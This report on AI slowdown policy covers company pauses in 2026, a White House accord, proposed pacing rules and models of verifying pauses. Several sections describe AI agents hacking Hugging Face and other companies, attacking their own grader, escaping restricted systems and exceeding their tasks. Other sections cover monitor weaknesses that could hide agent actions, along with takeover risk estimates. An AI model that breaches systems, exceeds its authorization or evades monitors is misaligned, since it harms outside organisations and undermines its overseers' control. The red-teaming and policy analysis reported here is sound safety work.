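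The economist Alex Tabarrok replies, in UA.News's account, that regulatory capture usually happens slowly and behind closed doors, whereas people are arguing about AI rules in public. Three of the largest developers opposed SB 1047, which also counts against the charge of capture. Most start-ups would never come near the thresholds in SB 1047 or SB 53. Those laws would be hardest on a company that has just grown large enough to challenge the leaders, because it would have to meet the same fixed costs with much less revenue.

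Amodei's speed limits might even hurt the leader. If only models that advance the frontier have to wait, a company six months behind can catch up while the leader's newest model sits idle. A capability limit also restricts the leading company first. The tighter export controls he wants against China would protect American companies as a group, but they would not protect Anthropic from OpenAI.

The charge is more serious when applied to who does the testing. HotAir's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) claims that the organisations likely to supply auditors have financial and personal ties to Anthropic and its founders. The article is partisan and hostile, but few people know how to evaluate advanced AI, and many of them have worked for or with the companies they would inspect. A law could require auditors to disclose such ties and bar those with a financial interest. SB 1047 would have similarly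 barred members of the board that approved its regulations from having a financial interest in any company the board regulated.

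## Companies that delayed or paused their own models

American law mostly lets the company that built a dangerous model decide whether to hold it back. The company bears the cost of any delay, which may also benefit its rivals. OpenAI and Anthropic both held models back in 2026, although early that year Anthropic had withdrawn a promise that might have forced it to stop for much longer.

### Anthropic's promise and its removal

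In 2023 Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy, promising to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. The policy sorted models into safety levels. According to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), a Spanish-language account of a Bloomberg article, a level 2 model might give instructions for a biological weapon, but not reliably, and in no more detail than a web search. A level 3 model could seriously help someone with basic technical knowledge. If Anthropic couldn't put the level 3 safeguards in place immediately, it had to deliberately weaken the model or postpone its release.

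In February 2025 Anthropic's safety staff warned Amodei that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was about to launch, might help someone make biological weapons. Rivals were preparing their own launches, and he was closing an investment round that valued the company at over $61 billion. He ordered more tests. After nearly a week the staff decided that the model was less capable than they had feared, and Anthropic released it slightly late. Amodei called the decision painful. He said at a Council on Foreign Relations event that Anthropic had earlier held back the first version of Claude for about six months because it wasn't sure the model was safe.

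In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped its promise. According to Semafor, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that if a careful developer pauses alone, less careful ones will continue, and the world may become less safe. Some supporters of the original policy had also seen it partly as a trial for regulation. They hoped that if many developers adopted the same safeguards, governments would find it easier to require them. This could work even if every company were able to break its promise.

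Critics answered that Anthropic was giving up its experiment in governing itself. They have a point, because the new promise to pause no longer applies when rivals are close and the company is tempted to carry on, which is when such a promise matters most. The remaining commitment is similar to the pause Bostrom favours, in which the leading developer uses up its lead. But the old promise was never very secure either, since Anthropic could change it on its own.

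Amodei still says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Mowshowitz objects that Amodei doesn't explain how he would find out. The original policy at least named some dangerous abilities that staff could test for.

Anthropic continued to hold back some models even without the promise. The Next Web reported, in a timeline of the first half of 2026, that the company withheld its most powerful model from the public, called for a coordinated slowdown and then released the model anyway.

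### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, with some of their safeguards reduced. According to OpenAI, the agents communicated through channels they weren't allowed to use, exploited flaws in shared systems, reached the internet and got into other organisations' computers. An unreleased research model was mainly responsible. One of the organisations was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that Hugging Face had detected the intrusion about a week before OpenAI announced on 21 July that its agents were behind it.

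The attack hurt nobody and did little economic damage. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that it should still be treated as a serious warning. The agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that graded them. He worries that in 6 to 12 months, a group of agents with similar aims but greater abilities could take over computers across the whole internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. This forecast is his own judgment, and it assumes that developers won't have fixed the agents' behaviour by then.

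Other companies had similar but smaller incidents. KTVU reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that Claude had hacked three organisations. Meta said that a mistake in a test's setup had let its Muse model reach the internet, where it hacked another company. Google disclosed in September that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May, using passwords it had guessed or found. Like the attack on Hugging Face, these all happened during security tests, so delaying the models' release would not have prevented them.

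### OpenAI's two pauses

On 20 July OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research systems, and it shut down a service it used for training, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company also stopped its most advanced models from running code or using tools with internet access in its research clusters. It restored a more limited way of running code fairly quickly, then reviewed each workload separately.

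OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model practises tasks and is rewarded for doing them well. OpenAI announced the pause on 18 August, when its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. That run restarted on 28 August, according to the company's post *Path to Astra*.

In September OpenAI wrote that the pause "did not halt all research". The company continued smaller training runs and tests, and moved safety and alignment work to its more secure systems first. It also released GPT-6 Astra in September, less than a month after deciding that Astra models might be good enough at hacking to reach the "critical" level of its safety policy.

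Under the new rules, OpenAI isolates model-written code more strongly when running it and watches its models more closely. Automated detectors inspect a model's internal activity each time it produces a token, and pass anything suspicious to slower, more thorough systems. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of spotting a problem. If an alert is among the most serious, staff have another 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm, and are supposed to pause the work if they can't. An agent could do a lot of damage in an hour, but before the attack OpenAI hadn't monitored some of this work at all.

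The second pause came weeks later. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that in September a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. Shortly before that, according to The Insider's Russian report *OpenAI возобновила обучение самых мощных ИИ-моделей, отключив их от интернета*, it had emerged that OpenAI's agents had exceeded their tasks while collecting data from US government websites. OpenAI paused all training and evaluation of its most capable models, as well as their internal use with tools. The August pause had covered only one kind of training, and only for models intended for release.

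OpenAI's September pause has ended. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that it resumed reinforcement learning and internal use on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. OpenAI announced this on 23 October, so for three weeks a rival deciding whether to hold back too could have thought that OpenAI was still paused.

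OpenAI used the pause to have teams of agents try to escape from its restricted systems. Some succeeded, finding previously unknown software flaws, moving between systems and reaching the live internet. One flaw was in Brotli, a compression tool used by popular web software, and could have let attackers run their own code on other people's systems. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses and cut off internet access before it resumed training. In the statement ANI quotes, the company said none of the escape routes it found was both easy for agents to use and invisible to its monitors.

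That standard is modest because it leaves open a route that takes some effort. The day before OpenAI's announcement, the outside safety groups METR and Redwood Research reported several weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's systems earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had patched every flaw that affected the safeguards it was using, but neither group had checked the fixes.

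In late September OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, an update to its flagship model that it had planned to release in October, according to the Wall Street Journal. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the model wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what kind of work it had done. OpenAI never released that model, and on 17 November it released GPT-6.2 Astra instead. Bloomberg reports that the new model makes better slides and spreadsheets and costs less to use, but gives no measure of how often the model exceeds its authority, so outsiders can't tell how much safer it is than GPT-6.1 Astra.

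### The call for help with slowing down

Anthropic also halted external cybersecurity evaluations in the summer and paused the riskier parts of its reinforcement learning for several weeks, according to its August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. It kept releasing models. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* notes that it continued to update Mythos and Fable, its most advanced models, in the following months.

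Many people building these systems wanted a way to slow everyone down together. In July, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that 1,386 of them have signed. They warned that companies might soon automate AI research, and that AI's abilities could then grow faster than people's ability to understand or control them. The signatories included Amodei, Pachocki of OpenAI, Shane Legg of Google DeepMind, and Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist of Meta AI.

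The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for a deliberate slowdown, so that the option exists if people decide to use it. They did not ask for the slowdown itself. They said the effort was needed because every company and country is under strong pressure not to slow down alone. Ilya Sutskever, a signatory who heads the AI company Safe Superintelligence, added that the plan works only if it is international, and that doing it badly could make things worse.

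The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) lists the main criticisms. Some people saw an attempt at regulatory capture or thought the signatories were naive about China. Others asked why the industry needed the US government to halt work that companies could halt themselves. OpenAI's later pauses partly support that last criticism, since the company stopped much of this work without being told to, but only for days or weeks. Rivals only months behind would overtake a company that stopped alone for a year, and AI would keep advancing. The signatories' request therefore makes sense for a pause that long, but a company should still take the short pauses it can manage alone. John Schulman, one of the signatories, said he would like companies to start designing ways to slow down before the government gets involved.

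Amodei made a similar case in his September essay. When people proposed a pause in 2023, he thought it made little sense because nobody could have used the time well. Models then were too weak to deceive anyone or act independently and coherently, so studying them to learn how to control later systems was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now thinks researchers can learn so much from current models that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

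He proposed three steps. First, each company would give independent evaluators the same kind of access as its employees. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government help where such agreements are legally difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step, and OpenAI soon followed. According to Mowshowitz, neither has fully kept this promise, because evaluators with complete access could see trade secrets. Limited access weakens the later steps too, since companies that agree to slow down need someone to check that the others are also slowing down.

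### Anthropic's postponed training

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* reports that no incident prompted the decision, and that Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its safety and security by January. Anthropic had also delayed full internal use of one advanced model and paused the general release of new ones. By early December both of OpenAI's pauses had ended, but Anthropic's delay continued.

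Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, including some senior team leaders. The company had also fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems and set up restricted computing clusters to make its most sensitive models harder to steal. These changes are substantial, but most of the measurable ones concern security. Nobody has shown how much the delay will improve the next model's alignment.

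Smaller research projects continued during the delay. UA.News reports that Amodei acknowledges in the notes to his essay that these projects will make up for some of the lost time, but by no means all of it.

METR, which reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff, estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. METR's researchers believed that much of the speedup came from AI's own help. If Anthropic kept up that pace but made no progress for six weeks of the year, it would still make 2 × 46/52, or nearly 1.8 times, as much progress as in a full year at the old pace. The delay does sacrifice progress Anthropic could have made, but it is far too short to offset the speedup.

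Anthropic's new 14-day wait before a model may help build later ones is meant to slow the acceleration of AI development. The wait is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require, and Reuters sees the difference as a sign of the pressure on companies to keep up with rivals. If each generation of models takes six months to build the next, a 14-day wait makes the cycle at most 8 percent longer. For now, the wait may be most useful as a trial, since Anthropic can find out whether the rule is workable before anyone else has to follow it. Amodei says the company may lengthen the wait over time.

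### What the delays cost

In August, OpenAI wrote of great cost and delays to its research, and in November it wrote that its September pause had come "at a real competitive cost". It gave no figure either time. Amodei says that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. The available figures cover time, staff and computing power, not lost sales or market share.

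OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the model activity it covers. Unlike the cost of a pause, this expense continues after training resumes. If the company spends $1 billion a year running the models it monitors, monitoring them would cost about another $200 million.

The lengths of the delays are easier to compare. WPXI quotes Amodei as calling a six-week delay "substantial", because the leading American developers are usually within a few months of one another and seldom lead their Chinese rivals by more than six to 12 months. The table shows how much of a three-month lead over an American rival, or a six-month lead over a Chinese one, each delay would use up if the company made no progress during it.

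| Delay | Length | Share of a three-month lead | Share of a six-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's summer pause in reinforcement learning | 14 days | 15% | 8% |
| OpenAI's September pause | 11 days | 12% | 6% |
| OpenAI's flagship update, from October to 17 November | 17 to 47 days | 19–52% | 9–26% |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay | At least 42 days | At least 46% | At least 23% |
| Anthropic's wait before using a new model | 14 days per model | 15% | 8% |

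These shares overstate what the companies lost, because other research continued. OpenAI also lost less from the delay to its flagship than its length would imply, because customers eventually got a later model than the one they would have had in October.

OpenAI did lose ground in the autumn. According to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026), a Japanese report, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had beaten GPT-6 Astra on some coding tests before OpenAI released GPT-6.2, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had passed it on a combined index by the research firm Artificial Analysis. On the current version of that index, GPT-6 Astra scores about 57, Gemini 4 Carbon scores 60 and Claude Fable 5.2 scores 65. GPT-6.2 Astra scores 62, which put OpenAI back ahead of Google but not Anthropic. The pauses may have contributed to OpenAI's loss of ground, but Anthropic and Google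 might have overtaken GPT-6 Astra anyway, and nobody knows how GPT-6.1 Astra would have scored.

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day it announced its delay, less than two weeks after its stock market debut. The rise doesn't show that investors welcomed the delay, because a single day's price has many causes and the shares had fallen below their initial price of $83 the week before. But it suggests that investors didn't think a six-week delay would ruin the company.

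The financial cost of a delay depends mostly on whether customers leave for good. Suppose a new model would add $10 billion a year to a company's revenue. If the company releases it six weeks late and customers wait, it loses about $1.2 billion. If a tenth of the new business goes permanently to a rival in the meantime, the company loses another $1 billion every year. That loss is more likely in a long pause, because customers have little reason to switch until a rival's product is clearly better. The autumn's delays are therefore weak evidence about what it would cost one company to stop for a year, even if each delay was affordable.

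### The White House accord

In September the government sought a joint commitment from the leading companies, but not a joint slowdown. President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, now part of SpaceX, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on the 29th. The companies agreed to set up internal controls, bring in outside auditors and have a board committee oversee the work. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit.

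It also had few dates until 3 December, when members of the administration's AI task force met the companies. CNA (2026), which carried a Reuters report of the meeting, quotes the White House as saying that by 31 December 2026 each company will form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it plans to introduce controls that keep models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. The companies committed to having minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, but promised only to "aim" for a first review by an independent board committee by the same date.

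A company that misses these dates may be embarrassed but faces no fine under the accord. Each company also chooses its own auditor, who may hesitate to criticise a client. The accord may still be useful at companies that had done less than Anthropic and OpenAI, which had already agreed to admit outside evaluators. But none of the dates concerns the pace of development, so a company could meet all of them without delaying any model.

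A large developer could make some of these promises enforceable by writing them into the safety framework it publishes under California's SB 53, but it could also leave them out.

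## Proposals for a temporary slowdown and its terms

The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* asked for tools to slow AI development but didn't say what a slowdown should look like. About a week later, the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, released *How to pace the US frontier*, which proposes four rules that the US government could impose on its own companies. The group had already published a plan for a much longer slowdown agreed with China.

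### Four ways to slow a company down

The simplest rule is a pause on improving the most advanced models, including those a company uses only internally. The government could enforce it by requiring companies to use all their compute to serve customers, leaving none for training. Researchers could still find ways to run existing models more cheaply, and companies might stockpile training data for later. The group sees this pause as a stopgap until the government can introduce a better rule.

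The second rule sets minimum shares of compute, for example 70 percent for customers and 25 percent for safety research, which leaves 5 percent for making models more capable. Inspectors would struggle to tell safety research from capability research because many projects mix the two. The group would therefore make companies publish the code and results of nearly everything they run on the safety share. A company that used this share to improve its models would then be funding improvements that its competitors could also use. But companies may keep their best methods out of work they have to publish, which would make the safety research less relevant to the newest models. The group suggests starting with a safety share of about 5 percent and raising it once the publication rules work.

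The third rule would impose a lag before companies could use new models for AI research. In the group's example, only models that finished training at least nine months earlier could help build new ones. Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days is similar but much shorter. The lag would give a misaligned model less opportunity to sabotage its successor, and the public would probably get each model before the company's own researchers could use it for this work. The rule slows progress most if AI is rapidly speeding up AI research, so people who doubt this will happen have less reason to object to it. The group recommends choosing either the compute shares or the lag, not both.

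The fourth rule limits the danger directly. Independent assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the existential risk from each company's work, and the government would cap it at, say, 1 percent a month. A company could then advance quickly when it had strong evidence of safety, and would have a reason to choose safer but less efficient designs. The AI Futures Project thinks this would be the best rule if the government carried it out well. But it depends on the assessors' judgment, so companies would pressure them, and a hostile government could use a high estimate to punish a company it disliked. Rules about compute are harder to abuse because auditors can count chips.

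One percent a month is a very high limit. US aviation rules allow a catastrophic failure at most once in a billion flight hours, and 1 percent a month is nearly 14,000 times that hourly rate. The risk also accumulates across companies and months. In the group's example, companies at full speed take 18 months to get from AI that automates all software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at virtually all mental work. This carries a 75 percent chance of an irreversible AI takeover, which a good risk cap might reduce to about 40 percent. If three companies each incur 1 percent a month for 18 months, the cumulative hazard is 0.54, which is a 42 percent probability of takeover. If the cap slows them so that the same progress takes 30 months, the probability rises to 59 percent. To keep it at 40 percent over 30 months, each company's risk would have to average less than 0.6 percent a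 month.

The group is confident that strict pacing should begin by the time AI automates all software engineering. Its members' median estimates of when this will happen range from 2027 to 2030. They disagree about whether to start strict pacing now, but all would immediately try a moderate version so that the government and companies learn how to do it.

### Plan A

The AI Futures Project thinks the United States could slow its companies for about a year before China caught up, whereas an agreement between the two countries could extend that to several years or even decades. Its plan for such an agreement, *AI 2040: Plan A* (July 2026), aims to delay superintelligence until 2040 so that the world is ready for it, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). According to *Agreements Have a Clock*, by the economist Gan (2026), the United States and China would agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause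 in 2035 when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040.

Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project explained the plan's four principles in an interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) summarise. Countries should buy time by preventing AI from rapidly improving itself. AI companies should publish nearly everything about how they train models, though customers' conversations would stay private. Other companies and countries should be able to catch up, so that nobody has a monopoly. Finally, the slowdown should be reversible. If the deal collapsed after several years, countries might have 10 or even 100 times as much compute as when it began, and a new race would be much faster. The plan therefore calls for destroying data centres built after the deal if it breaks down.

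Kokotajlo doubts that a few months would be enough to solve alignment. Tests won't find every fault if a capable AI hides its real aims, and researchers may have to abandon several training runs on the way to superintelligence and start again. He thinks even a decade would probably be too short for human researchers alone. He hopes they will first align AI systems about as capable as human experts, which will then do most of the remaining work. This only helps if people can tell whether those first systems are aligned. The plan lets the pause continue indefinitely if nobody has solved alignment by 2040, so the pause could become the permanent halt that Bostrom warns about.

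The plan would still change society enormously. In the scenario, governments use tradable compute permits to limit economic growth to one doubling a year, and by 2036 or 2037 only 8 percent of Americans have jobs, while the rest live on a citizens' dividend. Spreading AI among many companies and countries is meant to prevent tyranny, but the plan offers less protection against gradual disempowerment.

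Plan A acknowledges that it is unlikely to happen and risky even if it does. Rodriguez and Cox report odds of 5 to 20 percent for it or something similar, and say that Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15 percent chance of total catastrophe even under the plan. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, reports a slightly lower range of 3 to 15 percent for the plan itself. He also cites Plan A's own estimate that, within a decade, the deal has a 48 percent chance of breaking down or being badly weakened. Ten years from 2029 is 2039, so the deal could easily fail before the planned restart. Friedman objects that a scenario meant to test a policy can't assume the political change that the policy needs. He is right that the plan doesn't show how to bring about that change, but it can still be useful as a description of what negotiators would have to agree on.

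### How inspectors would check a pause

The AI Futures Project expects that auditors inside each company, with help from whistleblowers and harsh penalties, would be enough to enforce a slowdown within one country. The auditors would check that compute recorded as serving customers was really used for that, and that the company wasn't paying a "customer" to generate training data and send it back.

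Two rival governments would need stronger evidence, because a state can tamper with hardware in ways a company probably wouldn't. Under Plan A, each side would declare its compute, inspectors would count the chips, and training would take place only in audited data centres. Engineers would modify other data centres so they could run models but not train them. Network traffic monitors could help inspectors check what the chips were being used for. If a crisis led to an agreement before any of this was ready, each country might have to shut down most of its AI chips for a while.

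Rodriguez and Cox report that about 99 percent of the relevant compute is in large data centres that countries could declare. The first checking equipment would cost less than $10 billion, and later equipment would add perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of each new data centre. Kokotajlo's team argues that a secret project using smuggled chips couldn't keep pace with the open ones. This is less reassuring after 2035, because the open projects would stop advancing during the pause and a secret one could catch up.

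### Whether a company can meet a risk cap

Gan has modelled both a risk cap and an agreement to pause in two single-author working papers. He calibrated the models mostly to the AI Futures Project's judgments and his own assumptions, not to measurements, so the results are implications of those assumptions rather than predictions. He used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra and write the simulations, and says he checked all the output.

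In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan asks whether a government can promise both that the monthly hazard will stay below a cap and that no advance will arrive more than 12 months late, which is about the time a rival would need to catch up. The hazard at any moment is

hazard = (h + k × pace) × e^(−S).

Here h is the state hazard of running the current model, and k × pace is the step hazard of building a stronger one. S is the stock of safety knowledge, and each increase of 0.69 in S (the natural logarithm of 2) halves both hazards.

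Without any safety knowledge, running the final model would carry a hazard of 2.82 a month, equivalent to a 94 percent chance of catastrophe within a month. This is about 57 times the cap of 0.0492 a month for three companies together, so reaching the cap takes about 5.8 halvings. If all compute goes to safety research, each halving takes about 2.9 months, and the work takes at least 17 months. Development takes 18 months at full speed, and the 12 months of permitted delay extend this to 30. The safety research fits within that period, but the companies also need some of the same chips to build the stronger models in that time.

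Gan proposes doing a year of safety research first. In the model, compute doubles every six months, so after a year a company has four times as much. It can then follow the original development schedule with an eighth of its compute instead of half, and keep the other seven eighths on safety research. This policy cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 8 percent, but customers lose 13 percent of five years of services. They get no services for the first 30 months.

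It is unclear who would pay for this, because compute has to grow 32-fold during those 30 months while the companies earn nothing from customers. That growth is an assumption of the model, and investors might not provide the money without a government guarantee.

The result also depends on how productive safety research is. Gan's main estimate is that a month of research at the usual level of effort removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard. He infers this from the AI Futures Project's judgment that a good cap would reduce the risk from 75 to about 40 percent. The table shows what happens if research is less productive.

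| Productivity of safety research, compared with the main estimate | Can a company keep both promises? | Five-year services lost | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 57% | No | – | – |
| Between 57% and 69% | Unknown | – | – |
| 69% | Yes | 13% | 8% |
| 100%, with the same plan | Yes | 13% | 2% |
| 100%, with the cheapest plan | Yes | 4.1% | 8% |

The cheapest plan spends seven and a half months on safety research alone and then gives customers 39 percent of the compute. A government can choose this plan only if it is confident that safety research is at least as productive as the main estimate suggests. Better evidence about that productivity would therefore make the slowdown cheaper.

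The starting risk matters just as much. If the full-speed risk were 10 percent (the latest AI Impacts median) and the cap and research productivity stayed the same, the final hazard would be only about four times the cap. Six months of safety research could then bring the state hazard down to the cap. But a government facing a risk that low would probably want a lower cap.

### When to pause

Bostrom's timing model favours pausing late, when researchers can study the finished system. In Gan's main scenario, it is best to pause at the start, because knowledge gained early protects every later model. A 12-month pause then, with extra safety research, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 15 percent. Pausing in the last of the scenario's 18 months of development would raise the risk, because the current model is already very dangerous to run and there is little development left for new knowledge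 to protect.

Waiting just over nine months before pausing becomes the best choice if stronger models make safety research three times as productive and half of what researchers learn early becomes useless later. The chance of catastrophe is then 27 percent, compared with 30 percent if the pause begins immediately. Even on these assumptions, which favour waiting, an early pause does nearly as well, and it doesn't require anyone to recognise the right moment.

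A slowdown can also do harm if safety research makes no progress. Gan tested versions of the compute shares and the research lag that each use the full year of permitted delay. Without that progress, the compute shares raise the chance of catastrophe by 5 percentage points and the lag raises it by 17, because dangerous models are in use for longer. A pause at the start still lowers the chance by nearly 5 points, but only because compute keeps growing during the pause and the company later passes through the dangerous stages faster. That result could reverse if rapid progress is itself more dangerous than it is in the model.

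### Why cheating gets faster during a pause

*Agreements Have a Clock* is about a leading country and a follower six months behind it. The follower gets 81 percent of its early progress from the leader's advances, through copying and the spread of ideas. If the leader stops, the follower has less and less left to copy, so it needs 12 months to close the six-month gap.

Now suppose both countries agree to pause. In Gan's example, each values cooperation at 2.5, an open race at 1.0 and a successful secret advance at 3.2. If inspectors catch the cheater in time, the other country restarts and the two are back in a race. Let q be the chance of catching a cheater in time. Cheating doesn't pay if

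q × 1.0 + (1 − q) × 3.2 ≤ 2.5,

which requires q to be at least 32 percent. "In time" means before the follower catches up. With a 12-month window, inspectors need to detect cheating at a rate of about 3.2 percent a month. If the window is half as long, they need to detect it at twice that rate.

The window shrinks because both countries keep installing chips during the pause. Compute doubles every six months, and research speed grows with the square root of compute, so the potential speed of research doubles every year. The visible gap between the countries stays the same, but a country that starts cheating later can close it faster. A secret programme would need 12 months to catch up if it began at the start of the pause, 8.6 months if it began a year later, and 5.7 months after two years.

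Better monitoring costs more, and each country will pay only as much as it gains from cooperating, which is 1.5 before monitoring costs. At Gan's assumed price, that pays for a detection rate of at most 5.6 percent a month, which deters cheating only while the window is at least 6.9 months. After 18.9 months the window is shorter than that, and the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than each country gains from cooperating. The table shows how that date changes with the assumptions.

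| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation works |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do equal safety research, and inspectors verify it | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never works |
| The other country needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never works |

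Equal safety research helps by making cooperation safer and therefore more valuable, so countries are less tempted to cheat and willing to pay more for monitoring. Cheaper monitoring helps more directly. The example also ends at the 31.8-month figure, because a cheater who started later wouldn't catch up before the planned restart at 36 months.

The 18.9 months are not an estimate of how long a real agreement would last. Gan chose the values of 2.5, 1.0 and 3.2 assuming that a race carries a 40 percent chance of catastrophe, but the chance is 80 percent in his own simulations. At that level of danger, the leader would rather stay paused than restart the race, so its threat to respond to cheating isn't believable at first. Safety research gradually makes a race less dangerous, but even then cooperation works only between about months 6 and 10. The example also treats a temporary lead as decisive,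 whereas in the simulation a follower that cheats from the start overtakes the paused leader, but the leader still finishes first after it restarts.

Deterring cheating is also a weaker standard than stopping it. With a 32 percent chance of detection in time, a country that cheats anyway succeeds 68 percent of the time. To reduce the chance of success to 10 percent with a 12-month window, inspectors would need a detection rate of 19 percent a month, more than three times what either country would pay for.

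Governments' fear of letting a rival's inspectors see military secrets may limit monitoring more than money does. In Gan's example, monitoring uses up more than half of each country's gain from cooperation even at the start. The true share is probably tiny if Plan A is right that the first equipment would cost less than $10 billion. But Gan counts only the resources that monitoring uses, not the risk of exposing secrets.

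The point about growing compute doesn't depend on these values. Governments can't judge how safe a pause is from the gap between their best models alone. They need inspections that get faster over time, or a limit on new chips. This matters a great deal for Plan A, whose pause is supposed to last 60 months. The plan's rule on destroying new data centres would take extra compute away from a cheater after detection, but the cheater could use it until then.

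### When only one country slows down

If the two countries can't agree, the leader can still slow down alone. Gan simulates this with the follower developing AI at full speed. The table gives the chance that either country causes a catastrophe.

| Rule in the leading country | Danger ends when the first country finishes | Danger lasts until both finish |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 99% |
| 12-month pause with more safety research | 29% | 94% |
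| Compute shares, with 5% for capability research and 25% for safety | 41% | 86% |
| 12-month pause with all compute for customers | 71% | 96% |
| Lag on models used for AI research | 87% | 97% |
| Monthly risk cap | 97% | 99% |

If the danger ends when the first country finishes, the lag and the risk cap make the world less safe, although both would make the leader safer if it had no rival. They slow development most near the end, when AI systems are most dangerous. This gives the follower time to nearly catch up, so two countries run very dangerous systems instead of one. The compute shares spread the delay more evenly. The AI Futures Project prefers the risk cap partly because it slows development late, but in this model the late slowdown is why the cap backfires.

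The first column of results assumes that the winner can protect everyone from the other country's AI. If it can't, the risk is very high under every rule in the table, because the follower's development remains dangerous. The best way to lower this risk is to make the follower safer, for example by sharing safety research with it.

An analysis published in December 2026 by ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China, is more optimistic about a US slowdown. It estimates that Chinese models are six to seven months behind American ones and would be 13 to 14 months behind if Chinese companies couldn't follow the American lead. It calls this "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding close behind someone else. Drafting includes distillation (training a model on another model's answers), theft, copying published methods, and buying training material once it gets cheaper.

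If American companies slow down, Chinese companies have less to copy. ChinaTalk therefore expects limits on compute or on automated AI research to shrink the US lead but probably not eliminate it. If American companies kept developing models at the same speed but released each one six months later, the gap might not shrink at all, because Chinese companies would also have to wait six months longer to copy them. This is a reply to people such as David Sacks, who is quoted in 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* as saying that with a lead of only six to nine months, "every month counts".

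Other evidence suggests that Chinese companies do depend heavily on American models. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* reports Anthropic's claim that five Chinese firms collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* reports that ByteDance's founder banned his AI staff from distilling other companies' models. A Chinese outlet paraphrased him as saying that copying Claude could at best keep narrowing the gap and would make pulling ahead difficult. But much of China's progress is its own. More than half of the world's top AI researchers are of Chinese origin, and Moonshot, a leading Chinese developer, denies that its latest improvements came from distillation.

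### Why the two analyses disagree

Gan and ChinaTalk agree more than their conclusions suggest. Both assume that the follower relies on the leader, Gan more strongly. In his simulations, the leader stays ahead under every rule in the table except a pause in which all compute goes to customers. But ChinaTalk considers whether the United States would keep its lead, while Gan estimates the chance of a catastrophe anywhere. A country can keep its lead and still make a catastrophe more likely if a careless rival gets close behind it with very dangerous systems.

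Their conclusions therefore differ mainly because of Gan's assumptions about danger. In his model, the follower's AI is as dangerous as the leader's at the same level of ability, and the follower gains safety knowledge only half as fast as the leader does at full speed. A US slowdown is less worrying if Chinese developers would be equally careful or would slow down when Americans did. If the winner couldn't protect the world from other countries' AI, every option is more worrying, including a race.

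How long the leader can pause also depends on how fast the follower does its own research, which Gan may underestimate. He assumes 13 percent of the leader's speed. ChinaTalk says the top American companies have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, and by Gan's square-root rule, a follower with a sixteenth of the compute would reach 25 percent. In the closest case he tests, 27 percent, the follower catches a stopped leader in about nine months instead of 12, and an agreement to pause works for 8 months instead of 18.9.

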